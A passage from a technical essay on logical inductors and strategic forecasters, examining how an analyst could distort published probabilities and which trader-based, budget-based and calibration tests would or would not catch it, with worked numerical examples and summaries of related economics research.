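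Changing the weights doesn't shorten the delay, because a trader far down the list still starts late. TradingFirm could admit traders faster, for example by adding all programs of up to n bits on day n. The 20-bit trader would then start on day 20, but the number of traders could double every day and exceed 10^30 by day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off of this kind between how much a forecaster computes each day and how quickly its prices settle, and they leave its exact form as an open problem. They also note that LIA has no definite running time until someone specifies the list.

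Twenty bits is very little, since a typed character usually takes eight. A rule that checks a claim's price, compares it with the record of similar claims and decides how much to stake might need 1,000 bits. With length-based weights, its ceiling in dollars is a 302-digit number, and the reinvesting trader would need about 34,500 questions to reach it. That is far fewer than with the plain list, but still more than most people forecast in a career.

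The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. If a trader takes 30 more bits to write in one language than in another, its ceiling is about a billion times lower in the first. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights hypotheses by the length of their programs, the choice of language has only a limited effect. Kosoy did not know whether the same is true of logical inductors, and pointed out that translation also changes how long a program takes to run, which complicates the question when traders have time limits. A strategic forecaster could announce that she weights traders by simplicity, which sounds impartial, and then pick a language in which the traders she likes are short.

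A short list of traders works much better than an infinite one for a client who knows which mistakes he fears. Suppose he names ten traders, gives each a weight of 1/10 and a budget of $1, and lets them all trade from day 1. The pot starts with $1 and rounding adds less than $1, so it never reaches $2, and no trader can win as much as $19. If the forecaster kept giving 50% to events that happen 60% of the time, one of the ten would win that much after about 150 questions. With a million equally weighted traders, the limit on winnings rises to about $2 million, but the number of questions rises only to about 720.

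A forecaster built on such a short list need not meet the criterion, since some efficient trader outside the ten may be able to exploit it. Kosoy observed that a forecaster that stops after N traders keeps its guarantee for those N. Rob is also right that LIA would lose every guarantee based on the criterion if it stopped, so the finite guarantee is separate from the criterion. The ten-trader forecaster has a better finite guarantee than LIA with a badly chosen list, which meets the criterion but guarantees almost nothing in a human lifetime. Rob similarly wrote that if a version of LIA with a good ordering did perform well, this would be for reasons beyond its satisfying the criterion.

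### A forecaster that sets its own prices

The limit on a trader's winnings depends on using MarketMaker's prices. MarketMaker sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, but if someone changes them afterwards, the combined trader may gain a great deal.

The analyst who adds 10 cents to LIA's prices for 1,000 days does this. Suppose she prices one new claim a day, LIA's price is always 50 cents, half the claims come true, and she publishes 60 cents. The trader in place 1 starts with a budget of $1, sells to her and reinvests its winnings. It could never win as much as $12 under LIA's own prices, but against hers it passes $12 after about 120 days and has about $730 million by day 1,000, if she honours orders of any size. Her prices still meet the criterion, by the lemma on finite changes.

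Unlike the criterion, the ceiling can be violated by a finite record, which is an advantage for an auditor. If the analyst had promised to publish LIA's prices with a particular list and particular weights, her client could run the trader in place 1 himself and know after about four months that she had broken her promise. He would need the list in writing beforehand. Otherwise she could later produce a list with the same trader in place 27, where the ceiling is about $805 million, and her record would be consistent with it.

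She might also keep to LIA's prices but fill the first 1,000 places on the list with traders she chooses, as in the earlier example. An honest seller in place 1,001 then has a ceiling with 303 digits. The forecaster's prices satisfy every inequality in the proof, but the one for this seller is far too weak to affect anything the forecaster does.

The ceiling therefore restricts her only if her client chooses the list and the weights and she publishes MarketMaker's prices unaltered. But those prices depend only on the traders and the published truths, so they would not reflect anything else she knows about the asset, and her client could run LIA without her.

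## Can a forecaster take advantage of traders' limited budgets?

An analyst who sets her own prices loses money only to traders who can still afford to bet against her. If she distorts her prices on questions that take years to settle, or waits to distort them until a trader has lost most of its money, a trader with a small budget may never win much from her. The unexploitability criterion rules out these strategies in the long run because it covers traders with budgets of every size, but an auditor who bets one fixed sum has much weaker protection.

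### Why losses need a limit

If exploitation were judged by winnings alone, even an honest forecaster would count as exploitable. Suppose a forecaster prices heads at 50 cents on every toss of a fair coin. A gambler stakes $1 on heads, doubles his stake after each loss and returns to $1 after each win. Each win recovers his losses since the last win and adds $1, and another win is practically certain to come eventually, so his winnings grow without limit. But he is down $1,023 after ten losses in a row and more than $1 million after twenty, and if he plays forever he will meet losing runs of every length. Because his losses have no limit, he does not count as exploiting the forecaster.

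Garrabrant and colleagues run into the same problem when they prove that the price of every claim converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60. But a careless trader might buy ten shares before selling any, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. It profits from every batch, but it could lose $400 while it holds 1,000 shares, and $4,000 the time after that. The trader in their proof keeps count of its shares and never holds more than one.

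### How Budgeter enforces a budget

LIA's list includes reckless traders as well as careful ones, so LIA passes every trader through a subroutine called Budgeter. For each world that is still plausible, Budgeter compares what today's order would lose there with what the trader has left there, which is its budget b plus its net worth so far. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in any of these worlds, Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest value of

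(b + net worth so far in W) / (loss from today's order in W)

over the plausible worlds W in which the order loses money. Otherwise it leaves the order alone.

Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 buys ten shares of a claim at 60 cents. If the claim is false, the trader has $4 left. The next day it orders 20 more shares at 50 cents, which would lose another $10 if the claim is false. Budgeter multiplies the order by 0.4, so the trader gets eight shares.

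These are also the last shares the trader ever gets. Once a trader's original orders, before any reduction, would have lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all of its orders from the next day on. Here the original orders would have lost $16. If the claim later turns out to be true, the trader collects $18 on its 18 shares and is $8 ahead, but Budgeter still cancels all its later orders. The same happens to a trader that stakes exactly its whole budget on a theorem, even if the proof appears the next morning. A possible loss of the whole budget is therefore enough to shut a trader out permanently, even if the forecaster never wins a bet.

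Budgeter never changes a trader whose possible losses always stay below b. A sensible trader therefore limits its own stakes, and the analyst can take advantage of how small those stakes have to be.

### Questions that take years to settle

Suppose, as before, that the analyst prices one new claim a day at 60 cents, believes each has a 50% chance of being true, and earns a $20 commission on each, but that each result now comes out 1,000 days after the forecast. A trader that sells her a share for 60 cents will owe $1 if the claim is true, so it has 40 cents at risk until the result is known. With a budget of $1, it can have just under 2.5 shares outstanding. It can sell them all on day 1, which leaves it unable to bet against the next 999 forecasts, or sell about 0.0025 of a share on each forecast. Either way, its expected profit is about 25 cents every 1,000 days, while the analyst collects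 $20,000 in commissions.

In the original example, traders had to sell 200 shares to her before the lie stopped being profitable, which put $80 at risk on each claim. If results came out overnight, the traders could reuse the same $80 for the next day's claim and would need only a reserve for bad luck beyond that. With a 1,000-day wait, 1,000 claims are open at once, so the traders need $80,000.

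A small trader could try to grow to that size. If it spread nearly all its money over 1,000 open claims, and the claims were independent, it would earn about 25% every 1,000 days. At that rate, it would need about 140 years to turn $1 into $80,000. If results came overnight instead, a trader that staked a sixth of its money each day would typically be staking $80 after about ten months.

But she has to keep the price distorted for the whole wait. A trader that sold at 60 cents can buy the share back whenever it likes. If the price is still 60 cents, it recovers its capital and makes nothing. If the price has fallen to 50 cents, it makes 10 cents immediately, whatever the claim's eventual result. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar round-trip trades to show that a forecaster that meets the criterion cannot keep pricing new claims well below its own later prices.

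When successive questions take longer and longer to settle, no fixed budget is enough to bet a full share on each. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a trader that handles this by scaling down each new position so that its open positions never total more than one share. The trader counts a position as closed only when the position is profitable in every plausible world and has few trades left to make. They use this trader to prove that a forecaster that meets the criterion cannot keep offering guaranteed returns of, say, 10% on substantial trades.

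The proof requires such a trader to profit infinitely often, but not quickly. Suppose the forecaster prices a new theorem at 90 cents every day, and the trader buys one at a time. The first takes one day to prove, and each later purchase takes ten times as long as the one before. By the time the seventh is proved, more than 3,000 years have passed, the trader has made 70 cents, and the forecaster has underpriced over a million theorems.

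### Budgeting for the worst plausible world

A trader's budget also has to cover its loss in the worst plausible world, however unlikely that world is, which limits how much it can buy. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 independent claims whose true chance is 60%. A trader that buys one share of each makes $10 on average and loses $10 or more only about once in 24,000 attempts. But until the results come out, a world in which all 100 claims are false remains plausible, and the trader would lose $50 in that world. With a $10 budget, it can therefore buy only about a fifth of a share of each claim, which reduces its average profit to $2.

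The worst plausible world may even be impossible. Take the ten claims that a certain digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and suppose each costs 20 cents. Exactly one is true, so a trader that sells one share of each receives $2 and will owe $1. But until the published list rules out the digit having several values at once, all ten claims are true in some plausible world, where the trader loses $8. With a budget of $1, it can therefore sell at most an eighth of a share of each. Once the list excludes those worlds, the trade is riskless and needs no budget. A strategic forecaster can therefore distort the prices of related claims with less profit to traders before the list shows how the claims are related.

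### Draining a trader before distorting

An analyst who knows how a trader sizes its bets can also make it lose money. Suppose an auditor's trader uses only the fact that assets like hers beat their rivals half the time. It sells whenever her price is above 50 cents, and it follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of its money that would make its wealth grow fastest if the 50% figure were right. At 60 cents it stakes a sixth of its money, and at 95 cents it stakes 47%.

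Now suppose she learns that four assets are each 95% likely to win. She reports this honestly, and the trader bets heavily against her. About four times in five, all four assets win, which leaves the trader with less than 8 cents of its original dollar. She then goes back to saying 60% when she believes 50%. The trader is right to bet against these claims, but it typically needs about 126 of them to get its dollar back, and by then she has earned about $2,500 in commissions.

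The forecaster can get a similar result without knowing more than the trader does. She can first distort her forecast on a question that takes five years to settle. A trader that commits most of its budget to that question has little left for the questions that settle next week, and under Budgeter's rule, a trader that commits its whole budget never bets again.

### Running every budget at once

If a trader's possible losses are limited, LIA runs some copies of it with budgets above that limit, and Budgeter never interferes with those copies. A copy with a $51 budget can buy all 100 of the independent claims above. If proofs take 1,000 days, one with $901 can buy a share of a new theorem every day at 90 cents, since it never has more than $900 at risk. If the waits keep growing, no copy can keep buying every day, but LIA's list also includes the trader that limits its open positions.

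A forecaster that uses up one trader's budget and then distorts its prices forever will still be exploited by another trader. The criterion also covers a trader that follows the same rule but ignores prices above 90 cents, and one that starts with fresh money after the four honest forecasts.

Traders also use up less of their budgets when MarketMaker sets the prices, because a trader that nobody opposes usually gets a price at which it hardly bets. Budgets run down mainly when traders bet against each other. An analyst who insists on 60 cents, by contrast, makes traders spend part of their budgets on every claim.

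The finite guarantee is still poor, because LIA gives large budgets very little weight. If the trader that needs $901 is 20th on the list, the upper bound on its winnings is a 278-digit number.

An auditor with one trader and one budget has no copies with larger budgets to take over, so slow questions, worst-case accounting and draining all remain problems for him. He could use a gentler rule than Budgeter's and let the trader bet again once its positions pay out. He could also keep the trader's program secret, so that the analyst doesn't know when it will bet heavily. He would still have to wait 1,000 days under either measure if a question took that long to settle.

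### What the criterion guarantees when results come late

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about average errors that bear on slow questions. Both concern a series of claims, one a day, that an efficient program can write down and that the axioms eventually prove or refute. Each claim gets a weight between 0 and 1 in the average. The weights may depend continuously on prices if an efficient program can produce the rule for setting them, and they must add up to infinity. The error on a claim is its price on the day it comes up, minus 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false.

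The recurring unbiasedness theorem holds however long claims take to settle. The weighted average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. An analyst who meets the criterion therefore can't overprice claims by an average of 10 cents forever, even if each takes longer to settle than the last. She also can't hide the bias by overpricing on even days and underpricing on odd ones, because the theorem also applies to the even days taken separately. But her average error may stay far from zero for any length of time before it comes close again.

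An example from the 2016 paper shows why the theorem guarantees no more than this. The claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the claims in a cluster are true or false together, depending on whether a digit extremely far into π is even. A forecaster that can't calculate the digit should say 50% every time. By day 1,111, the last 1,000 claims all have the same answer, so the forecaster's average error is at least 40 points in one direction or the other. A client who looked only at that average couldn't tell this honest forecaster from a badly biased one.

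If each result came out before the next forecast, the forecaster would adjust after the first claim in a cluster. The second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, covers such cases. It applies to claims on days picked out by an efficient rule, and it requires that a program can work out the answer to each of these claims in time for the next one. Formally, the number of steps must be at most a fixed multiple of the next picked day's number. The weighted average error on these claims then converges to zero.

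A fixed wait of 1,000 days doesn't prevent this. We can split the daily claims into 1,000 series, each with one claim every 1,000 days, so that each result is known before the next claim in its series. The average error tends to zero in every series, and therefore overall. But suppose it takes n² steps to work out the answer to the claim on day n. For each result to be known before the next counted claim, each counted day must be roughly the square of the one before, up to a constant factor, as with days 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Only four of the first 1,000 claims then count. Only the weaker theorem limits the analyst's average error over all the claims.

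Neither theorem says when the average error must become small, so 1,000 days of distortion at the start would violate neither.

### Limited money in real markets

Economists have long argued that mispricing can survive because the people who could correct it lack money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that almost all real arbitrage requires capital and involves risk, and that a fairly small number of specialists do it with other people's money. In the paper's model, arbitrage can fail in extreme circumstances, when prices are furthest from their true values.

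A professional who sells a share at 60 cents and sees the price rise to 80 shows a loss of 20 cents, and his lenders may ask for their money back. Budgeter sets aside the full 40 cents it could lose as soon as the share is sold, because the claim might be true, and the rise to 80 cents doesn't change that amount. A strategic forecaster therefore can't force out one of LIA's traders by making a distortion worse, although she might well do this to a human trader whose lenders are worried about losses.

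Traders with little money can sometimes correct prices by publishing evidence. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes "shallow-pocketed" investors who spent heavily to identify overvalued companies and profited from correcting the prices by credibly revealing what they had found. Someone who catches the analyst in a distortion could do the same. This works better for facts about the asset than for her private belief, which is much harder to prove.

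Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how quickly traders undo a deliberate distortion of prices. They used Manifold, a website where people bet a play currency that they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi bet on 817 questions. They randomly chose whether to raise each price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone, then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. The gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points.

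| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Part of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Earlier evidence suggested that such effects disappear quickly. In a 1998 racetrack experiment by Colin Camerer, which Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes, but Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and the races were soon over. Other researchers studied historical attempts at manipulation, but nobody can tell what prices would have been without those attempts. Random assignment in the Manifold experiment removes that problem.

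Limited money could explain part of the result. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 cautious traders, each with 100 units of money and a different fixed opinion. After an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, the traders reversed about 40% of the push. A larger group of traders, with more money in total, reversed more of it. Traders who took the market price as evidence reversed less, and those who believed it completely reversed nothing, which suggests that trust in the price is another cause.

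In the experiment, tight budgets seem unlikely to be the main cause. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units ($2 at the time) to move, so undoing a push took little money. Lack of attention probably mattered more. Markets with more trading in the previous day closed about half of the gap within a week, compared with a fifth in other markets. Learning from prices may have mattered too. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the gap closed in a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although the evidence for this difference is statistically weak.

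Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets with a currency that users could redeem for dollars, pushing prices by 4 points. Prices in the two groups still differed on each of the six days with complete data. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in very large markets, because traders who are cautious or short of money would find it more expensive to undo, but they haven't tested this.

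### When the price-setter is the one distorting

In these experiments an outsider distorts the price and every trade against him moves it back, so several small traders can each correct part of the distortion. But the analyst sets her own price, so she can buy or sell at 60 cents all day and post 60 cents again tomorrow. Traders' orders affect her only through the money she loses, and if their combined stakes cost her less than her commissions, the distortion doesn't shrink. Her client therefore can't infer much about how quickly her prices would improve from the 44% of the distortion that disappeared in 60 days on Manifold.

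The analyst is more exposed than the outsider in another respect. On Manifold, a price moves against anyone who trades in bulk, and the outsider can lose no more than he has staked. The analyst has promised to honour orders of any size at 60 cents, so the 10,000th share is as profitable for a trader as the first. One rich trader could make the distortion ruinous for her, even on a question that takes 1,000 days to settle. If she is allowed to cap the size of orders, the cap limits how much a trader can cost her on each claim.

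## Can a forecaster time its distortions so that traders cannot profit?

A forecaster can time some distortions so that traders can't profit without limit. A bias on uncertain events can continue forever while giving traders little profit if it fades quickly enough, and a bias on days that traders can't pick out doesn't have to fade at all. But traders can profit without limit from a price that keeps swinging, and from two prices that contradict each other, even if the contradiction shrinks very fast.

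### Swinging the price of one claim

Suppose a broker earns $20 each time her client trades. He buys when she forecasts 60% and sells when she forecasts 40%, so she gains by moving her forecast between the two. A forecaster that meets the criterion can't do this forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a one-share trader, which can also be used to work out what each swing costs the forecaster.

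The trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and holds a full share by the time it reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has nothing left at 60. Each share therefore brings in at least 10 cents more than it cost. (The paper's outline of the proof puts the profit at 20 cents, which would be right for a trader that could wait for exactly 40 and 60. Orders must vary continuously with prices, and this halves the guaranteed profit.)

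More generally, if a price swings from below p − ε to above p + ε, the trader earns at least ε per full swing and never risks more than $1. After S swings, its net worth is at least Sε − 1 in every plausible world. So if its winnings can't exceed M dollars,

S ≤ (M + 1)/ε.

Under LIA, the ceiling M is about $6.3 million for a trader in place 20 with a budget of $1, which allows 63 million swings of this size. The limit on swings is far tighter if the trader reinvests its winnings. If the price jumps straight between 40 and 60 cents, the trader's money grows by half with each swing and would pass M on the 39th.

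LIA's ceiling doesn't bind a broker who sets her own prices, but swinging them soon becomes expensive for her. At $40 in commissions per swing, she has earned $640 after 16 swings, but a trader that started with $1 and reinvested its winnings has won about $656 from her. Questions that resolve slowly don't protect her either, because the trader sells before they resolve.

The forecaster could make the swings smaller each time. If the nth swing takes the price 10/n cents below 50 and then 10/n cents above, a trader holding one share at a time earns 20/n cents per swing, and its total profit grows without limit. If the swings are 10/n² cents each way instead, the total never exceeds 33 cents. Reinvesting doesn't help much, because a trader that holds shares overnight must have enough money to cover the loss if they fall to zero, so one that starts with $1 never gets past $1.94.

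### Testing a record for too much movement

Without a list of traders, an auditor can also look for excessive swings in a forecaster's probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much the probabilities move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If a forecaster starts from the right probability and updates by Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

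The proof works one day at a time. If the probability is p today and p′ tomorrow, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′). This is also the profit of a trader that sells 2p − 1 shares today (or buys, if the number is negative) and reverses the trade tomorrow. A Bayesian's probability today equals her expectation of tomorrow's probability, so this trader breaks even on average.

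For a claim that starts at 50% and eventually settles, the expected movement is therefore 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 5, which is 20 times its average. Each jump between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so the broker would reach 5 after about 125 jumps. In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the 5% limit also holds for a cutoff of 2.065, or about 52 jumps. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31, or 33 jumps.

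They then checked three sets of forecasts with a version of the test that averages over many claims. The last column is movement divided by the fall in uncertainty, which should be about 1 for a Bayesian.

| Forecasts | Number of forecasts | Movement relative to fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical questions, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that updates the odds during baseball games | 926,083 | 0.931 |
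| Betfair, a betting market, on sports events in progress | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, so the habit seems stable. On Betfair, most of the excess movement came from very small trades, and the ratio fell to 1.012 without them.

However, excess movement isn't evidence of a motive. The volunteers were paid for taking part, whatever they forecast. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who gets a steady stream of weak evidence may therefore revise too much without meaning to.

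The movement test is also poor at detecting a steady bias. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when the right figure was 50% and then updated correctly. With 100 records, the test rejected them 6% of the time, about as often as it rejects perfect Bayesians. A simple check for drift in one direction rejected them 52% of the time. If the analyst says 50% when she believes 40%, and leaves the forecast there until the result, the movement test can never detect the bias, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%.

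The forecaster could also avoid the test by forecasting the asset's price instead of a probability. Large repeated moves in a probability must be rare because it has to stay between 0 and 1. An expected price has no such bounds, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values is very likely under some process.

### Contradictions that fade

Suppose the forecaster prices a claim and its negation so that on day n the two prices add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. They fall short of $1 by 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and under a tenth of a cent by day 10. Over all days these gaps add up to $1, so a trader that buys one share of each every day can never win more than $1.

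But a trader can buy more pairs as the gap shrinks. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two claims is true, so a pair is worth $1 and buying it involves no risk. If the trader buys 2ⁿ pairs on day n, it makes $1 every day and exploits the forecaster. The order grows exponentially, but its size takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, so the trader is still efficient.

To make the order vary continuously with prices, let g be $1 minus the sum of the two prices. On day n the trader buys

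4ⁿ · g

shares of each claim, or sells them if g is negative. Its profit is 4ⁿ · g² in every plausible world, which is never negative and comes to $1 when g is 1/2ⁿ. If the gap shrank faster, say as 1/2 to the power n², the trader could replace 4ⁿ with 4 to the power n². The forecaster is safe only if the gap disappears or shrinks faster than efficient traders can scale up their orders.

This gives LIA a much stronger finite guarantee against riskless mispricing than against ordinary bias. Suppose the trader with the larger multiplier is in place 20 with a budget of $1. It never loses, so Budgeter never limits its trades, and its winnings must stay below $6.3 million. The gap must then already be smaller than 1/2³⁸⁸ dollars on day 20, the first day it trades.

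The guarantee depends on letting traders place orders they could never pay for. By day 40, the trader that buys 2ⁿ pairs is spending over $1 trillion a day to make $1. A bettor who starts with $1 and can't borrow would never have more than about $3.46 from the gaps of 1/2ⁿ, even if someone redeemed each pair for $1 immediately. In practice, a shrinking contradiction costs the forecaster little unless someone very rich bets against it.

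### Biases that fade

A trader can't scale up in this way when the profit depends on an uncertain event. Suppose the analyst forecasts one new claim a day, each has a 50% chance of being true independently of the others, and each result comes out before the next forecast. She overstates the chance on day n by d. A trader that knows the true chance and follows the Kelly rule multiplies its money by 0.5/(0.5 + d) if the claim is true and by 0.5/(0.5 − d) if it is false. The logarithm of its money rises on average by

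−½ ln(1 − 4d²) ≈ 2d².

The gain depends on the square of the distortion because a smaller distortion reduces both the trader's profit on each share and the number of shares the trader can safely sell.

If the distortion is 0.1/n, the total distortion grows without limit, but the squares add up to only about 0.016. The trader's expected log gain over all time is about 0.033, so its money typically grows by about 3%. The table compares this distortion with a constant one and one that fades more slowly. "Typical capital" is what $1 becomes if the trader gets exactly the expected log gain.

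| Distortion on day n | Average profit from selling one share a day, by day 1,000 | Typical capital when reinvesting, by day 1,000 | Typical capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $100 | $730 million | no limit |
| 10/√n cents | $6.18 | $1.16 | no limit |
| 10/n cents | $0.75 | $1.03 | $1.03 |

In the last row, a trader that sells one share a day has an average profit that grows very slowly but without limit. By day 1,000 the average is 75 cents, and chance typically moves the trader's actual profit about $16 above or below that. Its possible losses also grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit her.

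A theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 shows that no other betting rule would do better in the long run. It compares two sets of probabilities for an infinite sequence of independent outcomes, here the true and published chances. Either both give probability zero to the same sets of outcome sequences, or some set of sequences is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. For forecasts that stay away from 0 and 1, the first case holds exactly when the squared distortions have a finite sum.

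If the published chances were right, a trader who started with $1 and never borrowed would have at most a 1 in M chance of ever reaching $M, so the probability of unlimited winnings would be zero. That probability is also zero under the true chances if the squared distortions have a finite sum, whatever the trader's strategy. If the sum is infinite, a trader who knows the true chances makes unlimited winnings with probability 1, but this can take a very long time. With a distortion of 10/√n cents on day n, the trader would typically need about 10^65 days to turn $1 into $20.

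Kakutani's theorem requires independent results and distortions fixed in advance, and neither is realistic for an analyst who reacts to events. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, removes both requirements by testing two forecasters together, with a separate bettor who starts with $1 and bets against each one's forecasts. The two forecasts can be the analyst's private 50% and her published 60%. If both bettors bet as if the chance were about 55%, the product of their capitals rises by about 1.02% on each claim, whether it turns out true or false.

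After 1,000 such claims the product is about 25,700, whatever the results. So if the bettor against her private belief has no more than $20, the bettor against her published forecast has at least $1,280. With a distortion of 0.1/n, the product never exceeds about 1.02. Vovk also proves the long-run version. Suppose bettors cannot win without limit against the private forecasts, and the published forecasts never give 0% to anything that has a positive probability under the private ones. Then bettors can win without limit against the published forecasts exactly when a sum that behaves like the sum of squared distortions is infinite.

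Vovk's *On a Criterion of Randomness* had established a similar rule in 1987 for computable forecasters and sequences of results that pass every computable statistical test in a certain broad class. Later work in this line includes *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025), which uses a measure of distance equal to the expected log gain above.

The rule only partly carries over to the criterion. If the squares have an infinite sum and an efficient trader can calculate the true chances, that trader exploits the forecaster. But a finite sum protects her only from traders that bet on each day's claim at a single price and then collect. The framework also lets traders trade claims earlier, trade related claims, and count winnings in every plausible world, and each of these can make her exploitable.

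If the forecaster prices the claim for day n honestly at 50 cents the day before and then raises the price by 10/n cents, a trader can buy at 50 cents and sell the next day. The trader earns 10/n cents on each claim, and these profits add up without limit. To prevent this, the forecaster must distort the price for as long as the claim is open. She must also distort the prices of all related claims to match, or traders can make a riskless profit from the inconsistency. Even then, keeping the sum of the squared distortions finite can't be enough to meet the criterion, because the fixed prices in the earlier coin-toss example fail it with no distortion.

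### A known last day

The analyst might be honest because she wants to keep her client. Suppose he pays her $5 a day for forecasts and will leave as soon as he catches her lying, but both know day 1,000 is her last. On that day she has no future fees to lose, so she lies and collects the $20 commission if he buys. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to pay for that day's forecast. But then honesty on day 999 earns her nothing on day 1,000, so she lies on day 999 too. The same reasoning applies to day 998, and so on back to day 1.

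This argument, known as backward induction, requires both of them to follow the reasoning all the way and to expect the other to do so. If the client thinks she may be honest by temperament, she has a reason to protect that impression until near the end. The argument also covers only the loss of future business. If traders bought or sold shares on day 1,000 and she has to pay them when the results come out, she can still lose money by lying on her last day, unless she can leave before then.

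If the end date is random, the argument can't start, because no day is known to be the last. Suppose that after each day she has a chance c of working another. The expected number of further days is c/(1 − c), and each is worth $5 to her. If the client always catches a lie at once, honesty pays when 5c/(1 − c) is at least 20, so c must be at least 80%. But a single result can't show that a forecast of 60% should have been 50%. If he catches only 1% of lies, honesty pays only when she expects at least 400 further days, so c must be at least about 99.75%.

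The end date must also be random from the forecaster's point of view. An analyst who has secretly decided to retire on Friday knows which day is her last, even if her client doesn't. A random end also doesn't help traders whose profits build up slowly. If c is 99%, the market has only about a 0.04% chance of lasting for the 770 questions that a reinvesting trader in place 20 needs to reach its ceiling. The criterion adds no penalty in either case.

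### Days that traders cannot pick out

A forecaster might try to hide a recurring distortion by making it rare, for example by distorting her prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. An efficient trader can easily recognise these days, and it has a great deal of computing time for each of them because its time limit grows with the number of the day. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a short post that followed the 2016 paper, proves that if a forecaster meets the criterion, her prices on these days, taken as a market of their own, withstand even traders with exponential time.

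So the criterion rules out this schedule if the distortion continues forever, but that helps the client little, because the fourth such day comes after 179 years and the fifth after nearly 12 million. The post also notes that prices on the rare days can withstand exponential-time traders even when the full series of prices never converges, so an auditor can't judge a forecaster from a sparse sample of days.

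The forecaster can hide a distortion forever only on days that are hard to predict, but such days can be common. Suppose her asset has a 70% chance of winning on half of all days and a 50% chance on the other half, and she says 60% every day. She can tell the two kinds of day apart by a calculation that no efficient trader can finish in time, so traders can't detect the distortion. The criterion allows her this advantage because it limits the traders' computing time but requires only that some program can produce her prices.

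She is wrong by 10 points every day, and the squared distortions add up without limit. But a trader that sees only the price finds that claims at 60 cents come true 60% of the time, so it expects to make nothing by buying or selling. Learning afterwards which days were the bad ones doesn't help it predict the next. A trader with her knowledge could turn $1 into hundreds of millions of dollars within 1,000 days, but no efficient trader has that knowledge.

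For this to work, her errors must cancel out on every set of days that an efficient trader can recognise. If she also said 60% on days when the chance was 40%, the average chance would fall below 60%, and a trader could profit by selling every day without knowing which days were distorted. Because her client buys whenever she says at least 60%, he buys every day, and she collects $20,000 in commissions over 1,000 days. If she were honest, he would buy only on the 70% days, and she would collect about $10,000.

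## What can a forecaster with its own aims get past a calibration test?

A forecaster can blur the truth and still pass a calibration test forever, as long as the forecasts are right on average. The analyst in the last example says 60% whether her asset's chance is 70% or 50%, and her record looks perfect. Jain and Perchet prove that in the long run blurring is the only distortion that can pass such a test, and that it can benefit her a lot.

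### How the test works

In the game, an expert forecasts one event a day for a client. The expert knows the process behind the events well enough to calculate the true probability of each day's event, and the client knows nothing about the process.

The client checks the forecaster's record each day before he acts. He groups her past forecasts by value, and for each value he takes the gap between the forecast and how often the event happened. He then averages the gaps, weighting each value by the number of days she used it. If the average is within an error margin, he does whatever would be best for him if her new forecast were correct. Otherwise he ignores her that day and she incurs a penalty. If she later brings the average back within the margin, he will use her forecasts again.

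The client sets a margin for each day in advance, and the margins shrink towards zero. They can't start at zero, because an honest forecast of 80% always looks wrong after a single day. If they shrink too fast, an honest expert keeps failing through bad luck. Jain and Perchet prove that for any process whose statistics don't drift and whose long-run frequencies are the same on every run, there are shrinking margins under which an honest expert fails only finitely many times. But in the proof, the margins depend on the process, which the client doesn't know.

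The penalty has to be severe because an expert might fail on some days on purpose, which could make the events on the remaining days, when the client does listen, more favourable to her. Jain and Perchet show that her gain from this is at most proportional to the number of failed days, so a large enough penalty outweighs it. For an analyst who earns $20 whenever her client buys, their proof requires a penalty of more than about $68 per failed day, well above the $20 commission she could lose that day.

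### Blurring the forecasts

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with a place where each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster gives rain an 80% chance after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare her with a forecaster who blurs these forecasts and another who exaggerates them.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
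| Weather | wet | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | wet | wet | wet | wet |
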